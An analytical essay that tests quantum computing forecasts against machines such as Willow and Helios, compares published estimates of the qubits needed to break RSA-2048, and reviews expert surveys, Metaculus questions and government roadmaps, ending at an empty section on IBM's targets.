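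## A 2020 extrapolation of quantum hardware, checked against today's machines

Kalai and Dyakonov predicted that large error-corrected machines would never work. Until 2020, nearly all forecasters who expected them to work relied on expert opinion to estimate when. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, instead extended the measured trend in hardware. The first date in their forecast, the start of 2026, has passed. That prediction was right by the definition in their model, but by a common reading of its wording, Google's Willow chip had proved it wrong in 2024.

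### Counting logical qubits in fractions

Sevilla and Riedel tracked two measurements, the number of physical qubits in a machine and the average error rate of its two-qubit gates. They chose these because both matter a great deal and most laboratories publish them. Neither is enough alone, since a thousand noisy qubits can't support a logical qubit and neither can two excellent ones. They therefore combined the two into an index, the number of "generalized logical qubits" that a machine could support if it used the surface code:

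N_L = N_P × [4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) / log(p_th / p) + 1]⁻²

N_P is the number of physical qubits, and p is the two-qubit error rate. The threshold, p_th, is about 1%, and p_L is the highest error rate acceptable for a logical qubit, which they set at 10⁻¹⁸. The base of the logarithms doesn't matter, because the formula divides one logarithm by the other.

The formula follows from how the surface code scales. In the version Sevilla and Riedel use, a logical qubit of distance d fails at a rate of about √10 × p × (p/p_th)^((d − 1)/2). They set this equal to p_L, solve for d, and count (2d − 1)² physical qubits for each logical one. The expression in square brackets is 2d − 1. If p is 0.1%, the two logarithms are 15.5 and 1, the bracket is 63, and one logical qubit takes 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. A machine with 100 physical qubits at that error rate scores 0.025. A real code distance has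 to be a whole number, but the index ignores this so that it can score machines too small to hold one logical qubit.

An index of 1 means proof-of-concept fault tolerance, and an index of 4,100 means a machine that can break RSA-2048. The 4,100 comes from a published design that factors an n-bit number with 2(n + 2) logical qubits. At an error rate of 0.1%, 4,100 logical qubits would require about 16 million physical qubits.

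The target of 10⁻¹⁸ comes from a 2019 report by the US National Academies. Sevilla and Riedel describe it as suitable for calculations of about a trillion steps and say the exact choice matters little because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. That is roughly true of the RSA milestone, but whether a machine passes the first milestone depends largely on the target.

### From hardware records to dates

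The dataset covers machines announced between 2003 and the first half of 2020. It has 52 entries with a qubit count, of which 40 also have an error rate. Only 12 have the error rate below 1% that the index requires. The sources include company blog posts and journal articles. Sevilla and Riedel warn that laboratories tend to publish the numbers they were trying to improve.

Twelve index values, most of them from machines close to the threshold, were too few to extend into the future. So Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated the two measurements separately and combined them afterwards. They used 39 papers on superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020, since that was the hardware with the most data and, in their view, the best prospects. For each measurement they kept only the entries that set a new record, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the record:

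log(record) = a + b × year

Extending both trend lines gives the best projected qubit count and error rate for any future year, and the formula combines the two into an index.

To test how much the dates depended on which papers were in the dataset, they drew 39 papers from it at random, allowing repeats, and refitted both lines. They did this 1,000 times and recorded when each version crossed the two thresholds.

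| Milestone | Index | 5% of versions cross by | Median | 95% cross by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept fault tolerance | 1 | Early 2026 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | 4,100 | Mid-2039 | Early 2050 | Mid-2058 |

Their forecast for superconducting machines was therefore under 5% confidence that proof-of-concept fault tolerance would arrive before 2026, and under 5% that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist before 2039. (The paper's conclusion gives 2024 for the first date, but the abstract and the results both give 2026.)

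"Confidence" here describes how much the answer depends on which papers were sampled, and it leaves out the chance that the trend will change. Sevilla and Riedel say their intervals differ from the probabilities a careful forecaster would give after weighing all the evidence. The sample was also very small, and a typical redraw contained 11 record qubit counts and only 6 record error rates.

They tested the method by fitting it to earlier data and predicting the years that followed. One prediction in ten fell outside its 90% range, as expected. But the ranges were so wide that the test was easy to pass. With data up to 2015, the range for 2019 ran from 0.0000004 to 0.157, and the actual value was 0.0063.

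### Optimistic assumptions, and one pessimistic one

Sevilla and Riedel regard their forecast as a soft upper limit on the likely pace of progress, for three reasons. First, they extrapolated only from the best results. Second, they left out the connections between qubits and the trade-off between the number of qubits and their quality. Across all types of hardware, machines with more qubits tended to have higher error rates, though the pattern was much weaker among superconducting machines alone. Third, they assumed that exponential progress would continue, which they doubted most for error rates. Engineers can keep adding qubits, but there is a limit to how accurate a single gate can be, and beyond some point spending on more qubits probably helps more than spending on better ones.

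The dates also depended heavily on the choice of data. Fitting all the results instead of only the records moved the dates much later, while starting from 2014, the year superconducting machines with more than two qubits appeared, moved them substantially earlier. The researchers admit that this sensitivity lowered their confidence in the main model.

One assumption that the paper doesn't list works in the other direction. The forecast holds the threshold of 4,100 and the surface code's overhead fixed, so it allows for better hardware but not for better algorithms or codes. It therefore can't be an upper limit on progress.

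They did mention the risk of a sudden jump. Of 37 technological trends AI Impacts had studied, 32% had a robust discontinuity at some point, and the average rate was 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, the chance of a jump in any one trend between December 2026 and December 2041 is about 1.5%.

Neither number transfers easily to quantum computing. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that these jumps, such as the first nuclear weapons, were worth more than a century of progress at the earlier pace. The team had also chosen many of the trends because somebody thought they contained a jump, so she considers 32% an upper bound at best. A member of the team makes a similar point in a comment on the LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities*. Three of seven promising candidates from the post's list had jumps, but the categories were broad and most technologies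 within them may have had none.

However, a much smaller jump would be enough to upset this forecast, because the median date for breaking RSA-2048 is only about eight years after December 2041. Grace found five other clear jumps worth between ten and a hundred years of progress, and many less certain ones. She also notes that steady progress can look like a jump when a technology has to pass a threshold before it counts. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could finally fly far enough and crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Logical qubits have a similar threshold, at an error rate of about 1%.

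### Willow and Helios in the formula

The formula needs a two-qubit error rate for each machine. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.079% for Quantinuum's Helios, averaged over all the zones where the machine performs gates. Willow's rate can be calculated from its suppression factor, p_th/p, which is 2.14. With p_th at 1%, p is 0.47%.

| Step | Willow | Helios (trapped ions, outside the forecast) |
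|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits, N_P | 105 | 98 |
| Two-qubit error rate, p | 0.47% | 0.079% |
| log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) | 16.17 | 15.40 |
| log(1% / p) | 0.330 | 1.102 |
| 4 × first log ÷ second log, plus 1 | 197 | 56.9 |
| Square of that: physical qubits per logical qubit | 38,700 | 3,230 |
| Index, N_L | 0.003 | 0.03 |

Both machines have an index far below 1. Willow's 0.47% error rate includes every source of error in the chip, so the rate for its gates alone must be lower. But even at 0.1%, the rate Eisert and Preskill give for the best gates on any hardware, Willow's index would be only 0.026. With 105 qubits, Willow would need an error rate of about one in ten million to reach 1.

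Willow's measured performance supports the calculation. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reported a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle at distance 7, falling by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increases by 2. At that rate, reaching 10⁻¹⁸ would take 46 more steps, to distance 99, the same distance the formula gives. However, the formula assumes about 38,800 physical qubits for each distance-99 logical qubit, while Google's layout uses about 19,600. Correcting for this would nearly double Willow's index, to about 0.005.

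Helios is outside the forecast because it uses trapped ions. The formula also assumes the surface code, and Helios can run more compact codes, so its index may be too low. But *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* gives an effective error rate of 0.20%, which includes errors from waiting, and using that rate lowers the index to 0.012.

The regression extrapolates the best qubit count and the best error rate, whichever machines they come from, so a fairer test combines the two. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, lists IBM's Condor chip as having the most superconducting qubits, at 1,121. If the best superconducting gates fail 0.1% of the time, the combined index is 0.28. Steady exponential growth from 0.0063 in 2019 to 1 in early 2030 would have reached about 0.2 by the end of 2026. This rough comparison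 suggests that superconducting hardware has kept close to the median path.

### What counts as a logical qubit

Laboratories claim far more logical qubits than their machines score on the index. Gershteyn and Alber list 48 on Helios and up to 96 in a system of 448 neutral atoms built by Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. Helios scores 0.03 on the index, about 1/1,600 of its makers' count.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. A laboratory may count any encoded qubit whose errors it can detect. Helios encodes 48 logical qubits in 98 physical ones, and about two physical qubits each can't provide much protection. The index counts only logical qubits that fail less than once in a billion billion operations. If the target were one failure in a million, Helios would score 0.55 instead of 0.03, and it would reach 1 at a target of about nine in a million. Quantinuum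 measured a rate close to that, about five errors per million rounds, for the one distance-7 logical qubit that fits on Helios.

How well the first forecast did depends on the same choice. Sevilla and Riedel define proof-of-concept fault tolerance as an index above 1. No superconducting machine had reached that by the start of 2026, and none has since, so an event they considered unlikely did not happen. A probability of 5% gives a Brier score of 0.0025, very close to the perfect score of 0.

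But the paper introduces the threshold as a measure of "proof-of-concept quantum error correction", which many physicists would say Google demonstrated with Willow in August 2024. On that reading, the event happened more than a year before the deadline, and a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, which is very poor.

A defensible middle position is that Willow was a proof of concept for storing quantum information but not for computing with it. A few months after the Willow result, Preskill still hoped, in *Beyond NISQ*, to see logical two-qubit gates much more accurate than physical ones. On this reading Willow didn't refute the forecast, though "proof of concept" still badly understates what an index of 1 requires.

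By the model's own definition, the result counts slightly in its favor. Reaching an index of 1 with gates that fail 0.1% of the time takes nearly 4,000 physical qubits, and few people in 2020 would have expected a superconducting machine that good within six years. The median date will be a harder test. If the trend holds, a superconducting machine of about that size and quality should exist by early 2030, and only the slowest 5% of the refitted trends get there after early 2033.

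### A 2026 model that mixes hardware and experts

The second forecast, for RSA-2048, has thirteen years left to run, and some of its inputs are already out of date. In 2025 Craig Gidney published a design for breaking RSA-2048 with fewer than a million physical qubits. His 2019 estimate was 20 million, and the index implies 16 million at an error rate of 0.1%.

Gershteyn and Alber include this kind of progress in their model. Their target is a machine that can break the elliptic-curve signatures that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum. They estimate that this needs between 0.5 million and 320 million physical qubits, while the largest machines of 2026 have 1,000 to 1,200. The model has four inputs:

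- the number of physical qubits in the best machine, which doubles every 1.0 to 2.5 years
- the number of qubits the attack requires, which halves every 4 to 20 years as algorithms improve
- a readiness lag of 2 to 12 years between having enough physical qubits and running a working fault-tolerant machine with them
- surveys of quantum computing experts, which count for half of the final forecast

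The first three inputs make up the "physics model". A computer runs it many times, each time drawing a random value from each range. The resulting dates centre near 2052, while the expert surveys centre near 2038 to 2040.

A calculation with mid-range values shows where the later date comes from. The geometric mean of 0.5 million and 320 million qubits is about 12.6 million, or 11,500 times as many as the best machine has now. Closing that gap takes 13.5 doublings. If the qubit count doubles every 1.75 years and the requirement halves every 12 years, the gap closes in about 21 years, around 2047. A seven-year lag then moves the date to about 2054. Without the lag, the physics model's date would be only seven to nine years later than the surveys' dates.

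The lag is an assumption that Gershteyn and Alber added because raw qubit counts alone seemed too optimistic, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured it. The lag may count some work twice, since companies are developing error correction while they add qubits. But the physics model treats the number of qubits as the main obstacle and does not explicitly include wiring, decoding or error rates, all of which could be slower to improve.

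The experts' dates could be earlier because they have information that the model leaves out, such as unpublished results or companies' spending plans, or because people who work in the field are optimistic. The difference between the two targets probably doesn't explain the gap. The survey that Sevilla and Riedel used asked about RSA-2048, which takes a bigger machine to break than elliptic-curve signatures do, so the experts' date should have been the later one.

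Gershteyn and Alber give the two estimates equal weight. The combined distribution has two peaks, with about a one-in-six chance of such a machine by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050. The median, near 2046, falls in the dip between the peaks, so neither method gives that date an especially high probability. Gershteyn and Alber advise readers to use the cumulative probabilities instead.

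Gershteyn and Alber acknowledge that they blend the two methods without cross-validating them, and that they chose equal weights because they had no good reason to favour either. If two independent methods had both pointed to 2040, each would have given a reason to trust the other. Here they disagreed by more than a decade, so at least one of them is probably wrong, and averaging doesn't show which. The mixture only reflects the forecasters' uncertainty about which method to believe.

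The near-term forecast depends largely on how much weight the surveys get. With a quarter of the weight on the surveys, the chance by 2035 is about 8%, and with three-quarters it is 24%. The chance rises in proportion to the weight, which implies that the surveys alone would give about 32% and the physics model alone almost nothing. The physics model gives so little because, even if every input takes its most favourable value, the machine arrives around the middle of 2035. The one-in-six chance is therefore half the experts' estimate, and the hardware data add almost nothing to it.

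Both writers have owned cryptocurrencies, so they have a financial interest in the subject. However, they have published their code, and readers can change the weights.

Their physics model and Sevilla and Riedel's regression give similar central dates for breaking encryption, about 2052 and 2050. The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because the two targets differ and both methods assume that qubit counts will keep growing exponentially from small numbers. Sevilla and Riedel's dates should probably be earlier now that breaking RSA-2048 requires fewer physical qubits. A 16-fold reduction equals four doublings, or four to ten years at the growth rates in *Quantum Horizon*. On that rough adjustment, the date by which 5% of Sevilla and Riedel's refitted trends reach the target would move from mid-2039 to between 2029 and 2035, and the median from 2050 to between 2040 and 2046.

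## Estimates of when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048

Gershteyn and Alber's model assumes that the number of qubits needed to break encryption halves every 4 to 20 years. For RSA-2048, the leading estimate of that number fell faster, halving about every 16 months between 2019 and 2025. In 2026 several teams cut it much further, mostly by assuming better hardware. Forecasters have mostly estimated the date by asking experts, whose answers have also changed a good deal.

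### How Shor's algorithm finds the factors

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, one can pick another number, such as 2, and divide its successive powers by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 6. That means 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21. Since 2⁶ − 1 equals (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9, 7 and 9 each share a factor with 21. A conventional computer finds those shared factors, 7 and 3, almost instantly. The method fails if the period is odd or if the power at half the period is one less than a multiple of 21, in which case one can try a number other than 2. At least half of all choices work.

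For a 2048-bit number, the period can be hundreds of digits long, so no computer could list the remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer puts a register of qubits into an equal combination of all possible exponents and calculates the remainder for all of them at once. Measuring the remainder leaves only the exponents that produce it, which are spaced exactly one period apart. The quantum Fourier transform then makes most of the amplitudes cancel, and the machine returns a number from which a conventional computer can work out the period.

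Recent designs use a variant of Shor's algorithm by Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad that finds the sum of the two primes. For 21 the sum is 10, and solving x² − 10x + 21 = 0 gives 3 and 7. The variant needs fewer qubits to hold the exponents.

Nearly all the work is calculating the remainders, which an ordinary computer does for a single exponent in under a second. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, explain that a quantum computer has to calculate them for the whole combination of exponents at once, and that error correction makes each step take many orders of magnitude more resources. Designers therefore report the number of logical qubits, which measures how much the machine must store, and the number of Toffoli gates, which measures how much arithmetic it must do. A Toffoli gate is a hard operation that flips one bit only if two others are both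 1. Designers also report the running time in hours, which depends on how fast the hardware can check for errors and react to the results.

### From 20 million qubits to under a million

Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits that interact only with their neighbours, one error per thousand gates, a round of error checks every microsecond, and a control system that reacts to a measurement within 10 microseconds. They called the result a ballpark figure, and it is sensitive to the gate error rate. They warned that doubling that rate would raise the qubit count by more than 10%, and the formula that Sevilla and Riedel used implies that it would roughly double the number of physical qubits per logical qubit.

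Their design needed about three logical qubits for every bit of the key, because it did arithmetic on full-length numbers. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed how to avoid this by working with remainders. For example, 8 × 9 can be calculated from the remainders of 8 and 9 after division by 7 and by 11. Multiplying the remainders for each divisor, then dividing by it again, leaves 2 and 6, and 72 is the only whole number below 77 with those remainders. The quantum version works through thousands of small primes one at a time, reusing the same few qubits. It adds each prime's contribution to a running total and keeps only the leading digits. This makes the total slightly wrong, but the pattern still repeats closely enough to find the period.

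An earlier method cut the number of logical qubits about sixfold but raised the number of Toffoli gates from about 3 billion to 2 trillion. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) keeps the same idea but reduces the gates to 6.5 billion, with 1,399 logical qubits. It uses the same hardware assumptions as Gidney's 2019 estimate, so the two estimates are directly comparable.

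His count of physical qubits has three parts. The 1,280 logical qubits that hold the exponent are idle most of the time, so he stores them densely, using 430 physical qubits each. Another 131 logical qubits are in constant use and need 1,352 each. The remaining 170,352 physical qubits do the arithmetic and prepare magic states. The total is 897,864, which he rounds up to a million for slack. One run takes about 12 hours, and the machine needs about nine successful runs, so the expected time is 4.96 days.

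In Gidney's estimate, each logical qubit can fail only about once in 10¹⁵ rounds of checks. The best one on Quantinuum's Helios fails about five times in a million, which is five billion times as often. Gidney meets the target by using larger codes, of distance 25 instead of 7, with gates no better than the leading laboratories already have.

The 2025 design needs 22 times fewer qubits than the 2019 design, but it takes five days instead of eight hours. Multiplying the qubits by the days gives 5.9 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and about 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a saving of only a quarter. Gidney reduced the qubit count mostly by letting the computation run longer. This matters for forecasts because engineers will probably be able to build the smaller machine first.

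Gidney saw no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions, and other researchers changed those assumptions within nine months.

### Under 100,000 qubits, on harder terms

In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits and an expected time of about a month. They work at Iceberg Quantum, a Sydney company that designs architectures for other firms' hardware. They keep Gidney's error rate, cycle time and reaction time but replace the surface code with denser codes, which protect many logical qubits in one block. These codes need connections between qubits that are further apart, not just between neighbours as in the surface code.

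Marin Ivezic, a quantum-security consultant, argues in his review *Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) that such papers move the difficulty elsewhere. The decoder is the weakest point. Webster and colleagues assume that it reacts within 10 microseconds, but they simulated their codes with a much slower program and left the fast one for later work. IBM has a decoder that takes less than half a microsecond, but it works on a code of distance 12, and Pinnacle needs distance 24. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that decoding takes 30 to 100 milliseconds for some dense codes, which is 3,000 to 10,000 times too slow.

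According to Ivezic, Gidney objected to various parts of the paper, including the decoder, but agreed with its main point, that longer connections between qubits can greatly reduce the number needed. Aaronson called the claim plausible, though he had not checked the details. He noted that it assumes engineers can control 100,000 qubits about as well as they now control 100.

The original Pinnacle design keeps changing which qubits interact, but the wiring on a superconducting chip is fixed when the chip is made. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (Cohen, 2026) adapts the design so that each qubit connects to at most eight others, which raises the number of qubits needed to about 120,000. According to Ivezic, Iceberg claimed in October that a newer version could break RSA-2048 in 3.7 days with 72,000 qubits, or in 5.0 days with 99,000 qubits if the wiring is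 fixed.

Estimates for two other kinds of hardware are even lower. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 11,000 to 14,000 neutral atoms could break RSA-2048, using lasers to move the atoms so that distant qubits can interact. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* puts the running time of the smallest machine at 120 years. With about 102,000 atoms, the time falls to 97 days if each round of error checks takes a millisecond, but recent experiments took several milliseconds. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have computed with only about 500.

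The lowest qubit count with a practical running time comes from Alice & Bob, a French company that builds "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that rarely suffer bit flips. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that 22,593 of them could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. They assume no bit flips during the calculation, which in practice means each qubit goes about a hundred years between flips, and they acknowledge that this is far beyond anything measured. If each qubit flips about once an hour, extra protection doubles the count to about 45,000.

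| Estimate | Physical qubits | Expected time | Million qubit-days | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 5.9 | Neighbour connections, 0.1% gate errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | 4.5 | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | About 3 | Longer connections, fast decoder for dense codes |
| Cohen, 2026 | 120,000 | About a month | About 3.6 | Fixed wiring to eight other qubits |
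| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 | Movable atoms, one round per millisecond |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 | Almost no bit flips |

Nobody has built any of these machines, and the 2026 estimates in the table come from people at companies that would gain from a low estimate. The speed of the hardware matters as much as the error-correcting codes. If each error check takes a millisecond, which is typical of ions and atoms, instead of a microsecond, the design by Webster and colleagues needs 2.7 million to 9.5 million qubits to break RSA-2048 within a month.

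The arithmetic may still become more efficient. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) found that, with up to 1,806 logical qubits, a reworked version of Gidney's circuit needs 46% fewer Toffoli gates than his best setting. They caution that the time saved depends on the hardware, and that one of their changes slows down a neutral-atom machine.

### What a smaller machine does to the date

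The projected date depends heavily on how many qubits are needed. As a rough calculation, suppose the number of qubits in the largest superconducting machine, now 1,121, doubles every 1.0 to 2.5 years, as Gershteyn and Alber assume. It would reach 20 million between 2041 and 2062, 0.9 million between 2036 and 2051, and 120,000 between 2033 and 2043. Reaching the required number by 2041 is therefore barely possible under the 2019 estimate of 20 million, while for Cohen's design, which needs 120,000, 2041 is close to the late end of the range.

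These dates are probably too early for each design, because the calculation ignores gate quality and allows no time for making 100,000 qubits work together. The earliest dates also come from the design with the hardest decoding problem. A forecast that combines the lowest qubit count and the easiest assumptions from different papers describes a machine that nobody has designed.

The estimates set useful deadlines for people who have to replace RSA. Gidney supports a US plan, which the standards agency NIST made final in October 2026, to discourage vulnerable encryption after 2030 and ban it after 2035. He doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports the deadline because he doesn't want security to depend on progress being slow, so the plan's dates are not forecasts.

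### The Global Risk Institute's survey

Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk, has published an annual survey with the security company evolutionQ. In it, quantum experts estimate the chance that somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor an RSA-2048 number within 24 hours. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani), 26 experts gave an average chance of 28–49% within ten years, up from 14–34% the year before, and 51–70% within fifteen years. The fifteen-year estimate runs to 2040, so it is the closest thing to a direct expert forecast for 2041.

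Respondents choose from a few wide bins instead of giving a number, and the organisers average the answers twice, first taking each bin at its lowest value and then at its highest. These two averages form the range, so it isn't a margin of error and doesn't show how far the experts disagree. Ivezic's commentary, also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), includes enough of the counts to reconstruct the ten-year calculation.

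| Chance within ten years | Experts | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 7 | 0% | 5% |
| 5–30% | 6 | 5% | 30% |
| 30–70% | 7 | 30% | 70% |
| 70–95% | 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 95–99% | 1 | 95% | 99% |
| Over 99% | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Average | 26 | 27.5% | 49.4% |

The averages almost exactly match the published 28% and 49%. About half of the gap between them comes from the seven people in the middle bin, which is 40 points wide, so any of them may have meant 35% or 65%. The experts also disagree far more than the published averages suggest. Seven of them think the machine has almost no chance within ten years, and six think it more likely than not by a wide margin.

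Each respondent counts for nearly 4% of the average. If one expert moves from the 5–30% bin to the 70–95% bin, both averages rise by 2.5 points. Three such moves would add 7.5 points, about half of the rise since the previous edition. The panel has also shrunk, from 37 people in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. If the six people missing since 2024 had all answered under 5%, including them would lower the averages to 22% and 41%. Even then, the smaller panel would explain only about half of the increase. Some of the rise is therefore probably a real change of mind, for which the experts cited Gidney's new estimate and Google's Willow experiment.

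The estimates have moved less steadily in one direction than those in the surveys of AI researchers. Respondents in the 2019 to 2021 editions gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than respondents in the editions just after. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to the pandemic and scarcer investment, and regard the 2025 answers as a return to the earlier trend. But the panel is so small that a change of members could produce the same pattern.

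The panel also has no members based in China and few who work at companies building the large machines. The survey closed before Webster, Cain and their colleagues published their estimates, so its answers are already out of date.

However, the 24-hour limit excludes many of the new designs. Gidney's machine would take five days and the original Pinnacle design about a month. Ivezic estimates that a version of Pinnacle that finishes in a day would need about 381,000 qubits, four times the headline figure. A machine that takes a month would not count in the survey, though a government could use it to read old secrets. The survey also does not cover elliptic-curve keys, which protect much of today's internet traffic and which most designs would break far more quickly. Encrypted data could therefore be at risk earlier than the 26 experts' answers suggest, even if they are right about RSA-2048.

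### Which of the survey's forecasts have fallen due

The five-year forecasts in the 2019, 2020 and 2021 editions came due in 2024, in 2025 and at the end of 2026, respectively. As far as the public knows, nobody has built a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048, so each respondent's Brier score is the square of the probability they gave. Anyone who chose a bin below 5% scores less than 0.0025. Someone who chose the middle bin scores between 0.09 and 0.49, depending on which probability in the bin is used. Lower scores are better, so the most sceptical respondents in each edition scored best.

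Accuracy on 2024 tells us little about how good the forecasts for 2040 are. Someone who expects a quantum computer to break RSA-2048 in 2032 and someone who thinks this impossible should both have given it a tiny chance of happening by 2024, so both score almost perfectly. The ten-year forecasts will distinguish between them better, but the first of these can't be scored until 2029.

A secret machine able to break RSA-2048 would make these scores wrong. Of the 22 experts who answered a question about hidden research in the 2025 edition, most thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more, and 27% said more than three. Such a machine is very unlikely to have existed in 2024, because it would need hundreds of thousands of qubits and the best published machines had about a hundred good ones. A secret machine may be more plausible by the mid-2030s.

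### Metaculus and the smallest RSA number

Metaculus asks when a quantum computer will factor one of the RSA numbers, which RSA Laboratories published in 1991 as a factoring challenge. Saved copies of the page give median forecasts of 2035, 2039 and 2040. Without the date of each copy, these medians don't show a trend, and any one of them may differ from the current forecast by several years.

The question is also much easier to satisfy than the survey's. The smallest number on the list, RSA-100, has 330 bits, and an ordinary computer factored it in 1991. Under Gidney and Ekerå's formulas, factoring an n-bit number takes roughly 3n logical qubits and 0.3n³ Toffoli gates. RSA-100 would need about 1,000 logical qubits and 11 million gates. RSA-2048 would need about 6,000 qubits and 2.7 billion gates, or six times as many qubits and about 240 times as many gates.

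The forecast date for RSA-100 should be years earlier than the date for RSA-2048. The survey's average probability of RSA-2048 being broken within fifteen years exceeds 50% even on the low reading, and the high reading almost reaches 50% at ten years, so the date at which its experts give even odds is between 2035 and 2040. Metaculus users have given about the same years for RSA-100. They may be more cautious than the experts, many of them may not have updated old forecasts, or they may expect that nobody will use an expensive machine to factor a number that a laptop can factor.

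### Does the factoring record show a lack of progress?

Some sceptics use a simpler measure, the size of the numbers that quantum computers have factored. In 2001 researchers at IBM used Shor's algorithm to factor 15. A quarter of a century later, no one has factored 21 with a full run of the algorithm, and the records for larger numbers rely on shortcuts that use the answer in advance or on numbers chosen to be easy to factor. They conclude that factoring a 617-digit number, the size used in RSA-2048, is out of reach.

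In a 2025 blog post, Gidney replied that small factorings measure the wrong thing. The number 15 is exceptionally easy to factor. The algorithm does one multiplication for each qubit of the exponent, and each multiplier is the square of the previous one, modulo the number being factored. Starting from 7, the multipliers for 15 are 7, 4, 1, 1 and so on. Multiplying by 1 takes no work, so with eight exponent qubits, six of the eight multiplications can be skipped. For 21, starting from 2, the multipliers are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and none of them is 1. By Gidney's count, factoring 21 takes more than a hundred times as many two-qubit gates as factoring 15.

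So the step from factoring 15 to factoring 21 is about as large as the improvement in gate quality that a laboratory might hope for over many years. At one error per thousand gates, a run of 2,000 gates finishes without an error only 14% of the time. An uncorrected machine might still factor 21 after enough repetitions, but that would prove little, because random guessing also finds the factors of such a small number quickly. Larger numbers need error correction, and once it works, the record for the largest number factored should jump. By the 3n rule, a machine with 100 logical qubits has enough qubits to factor a number of about 33 bits, and one with 1,000 has enough for RSA-100.

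Both sides therefore predict a flat record for this period, so it doesn't support either one. The sceptics have better evidence in the fact that machines have stored data in logical qubits but done little computing with them so far. If nobody has factored a 30- or 40-bit number without shortcuts by the early 2030s, the qubit estimates will look much less relevant.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm as an earlier test that would be harder to fake. This problem is behind an obsolete kind of key exchange that 8.4% of the million most popular websites still accepted in 2015. Conventional computers can already solve it, so anybody can check the answer. Factoring a small number, even one of 128 bits, leaves out parts of the algorithm that RSA-2048 needs, but this test uses every component with only 208 logical qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that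 it would take eight or nine runs of about 5 million Toffoli gates each, and 6,656 cat qubits.

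## Company roadmaps for quantum computers and the government tests of them

Companies that hope to build machines on this scale publish roadmaps, dated lists of what they plan to deliver. IBM hit its early targets for the number of qubits, but the abilities that IBM and an earlier government panel expected from those qubits took about twice as long as planned to achieve. US government agencies have begun to test the companies' plans, and DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

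### A government roadmap from 2002

In 2002 the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for the US intelligence agencies, asked a panel of scientists to set goals for the next five and ten years. ARDA's updated version, *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004), called for a machine by 2007 with about ten physical qubits that could encode a logical qubit, correct its errors repeatedly and move its state accurately to another set of qubits. It called for a machine by 2012 with about 50 physical qubits that could run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, using every operation that fault tolerance requires and a concatenated code, in which each logical qubit is made of smaller logical qubits.

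It is fair to grade the panel's goals as a forecast. The panel called its objective for 2012 "a desired outcome, not a prediction", but it also wrote that it was realistic to predict small-scale fault tolerance within a decade. Most of the scientists who sent comments thought the goals were ambitious but attainable, and in 2004 the panel considered whether a faster timetable was possible.

Dyakonov assessed the goals in *State of the Art and Prospects for Quantum Computing* (2012), when the last of them fell due. He is a sceptic, but his assessment looks fair. He thought a "benevolent jury" could count the encoding and the repeated correction as partly achieved, but that the transfer of a logical state and the whole of the 2012 goal were "wildly off the mark". The best experiments he cited had corrected artificial errors in three to eight qubits. He repeated this assessment in *When will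 we have a quantum computer?* (2019).

Later in 2019, Google announced a 53-qubit chip, so the goal for the number of qubits was met about seven years late. According to Bennink and colleagues, the first tiny computations that were fault-tolerant from start to finish came in 2024–25, so the ten-year goal for what the machines could do took about 22 years to meet.

*The European Quantum Technologies Roadmap* (December 2017) made a better forecast than ARDA's panel. It expected logical qubits to outperform their physical qubits on a few kinds of hardware within five years, and algorithms to run on logical qubits in five to ten. Google's Willow met the first expectation in August 2024, 20 months late and on only one kind of hardware. Small algorithms on logical qubits followed within the expected period. The forecast was probably better largely because physicists had working components to reason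 from by 2017, which ARDA's panel mostly lacked.

### IBM's targets, year by year

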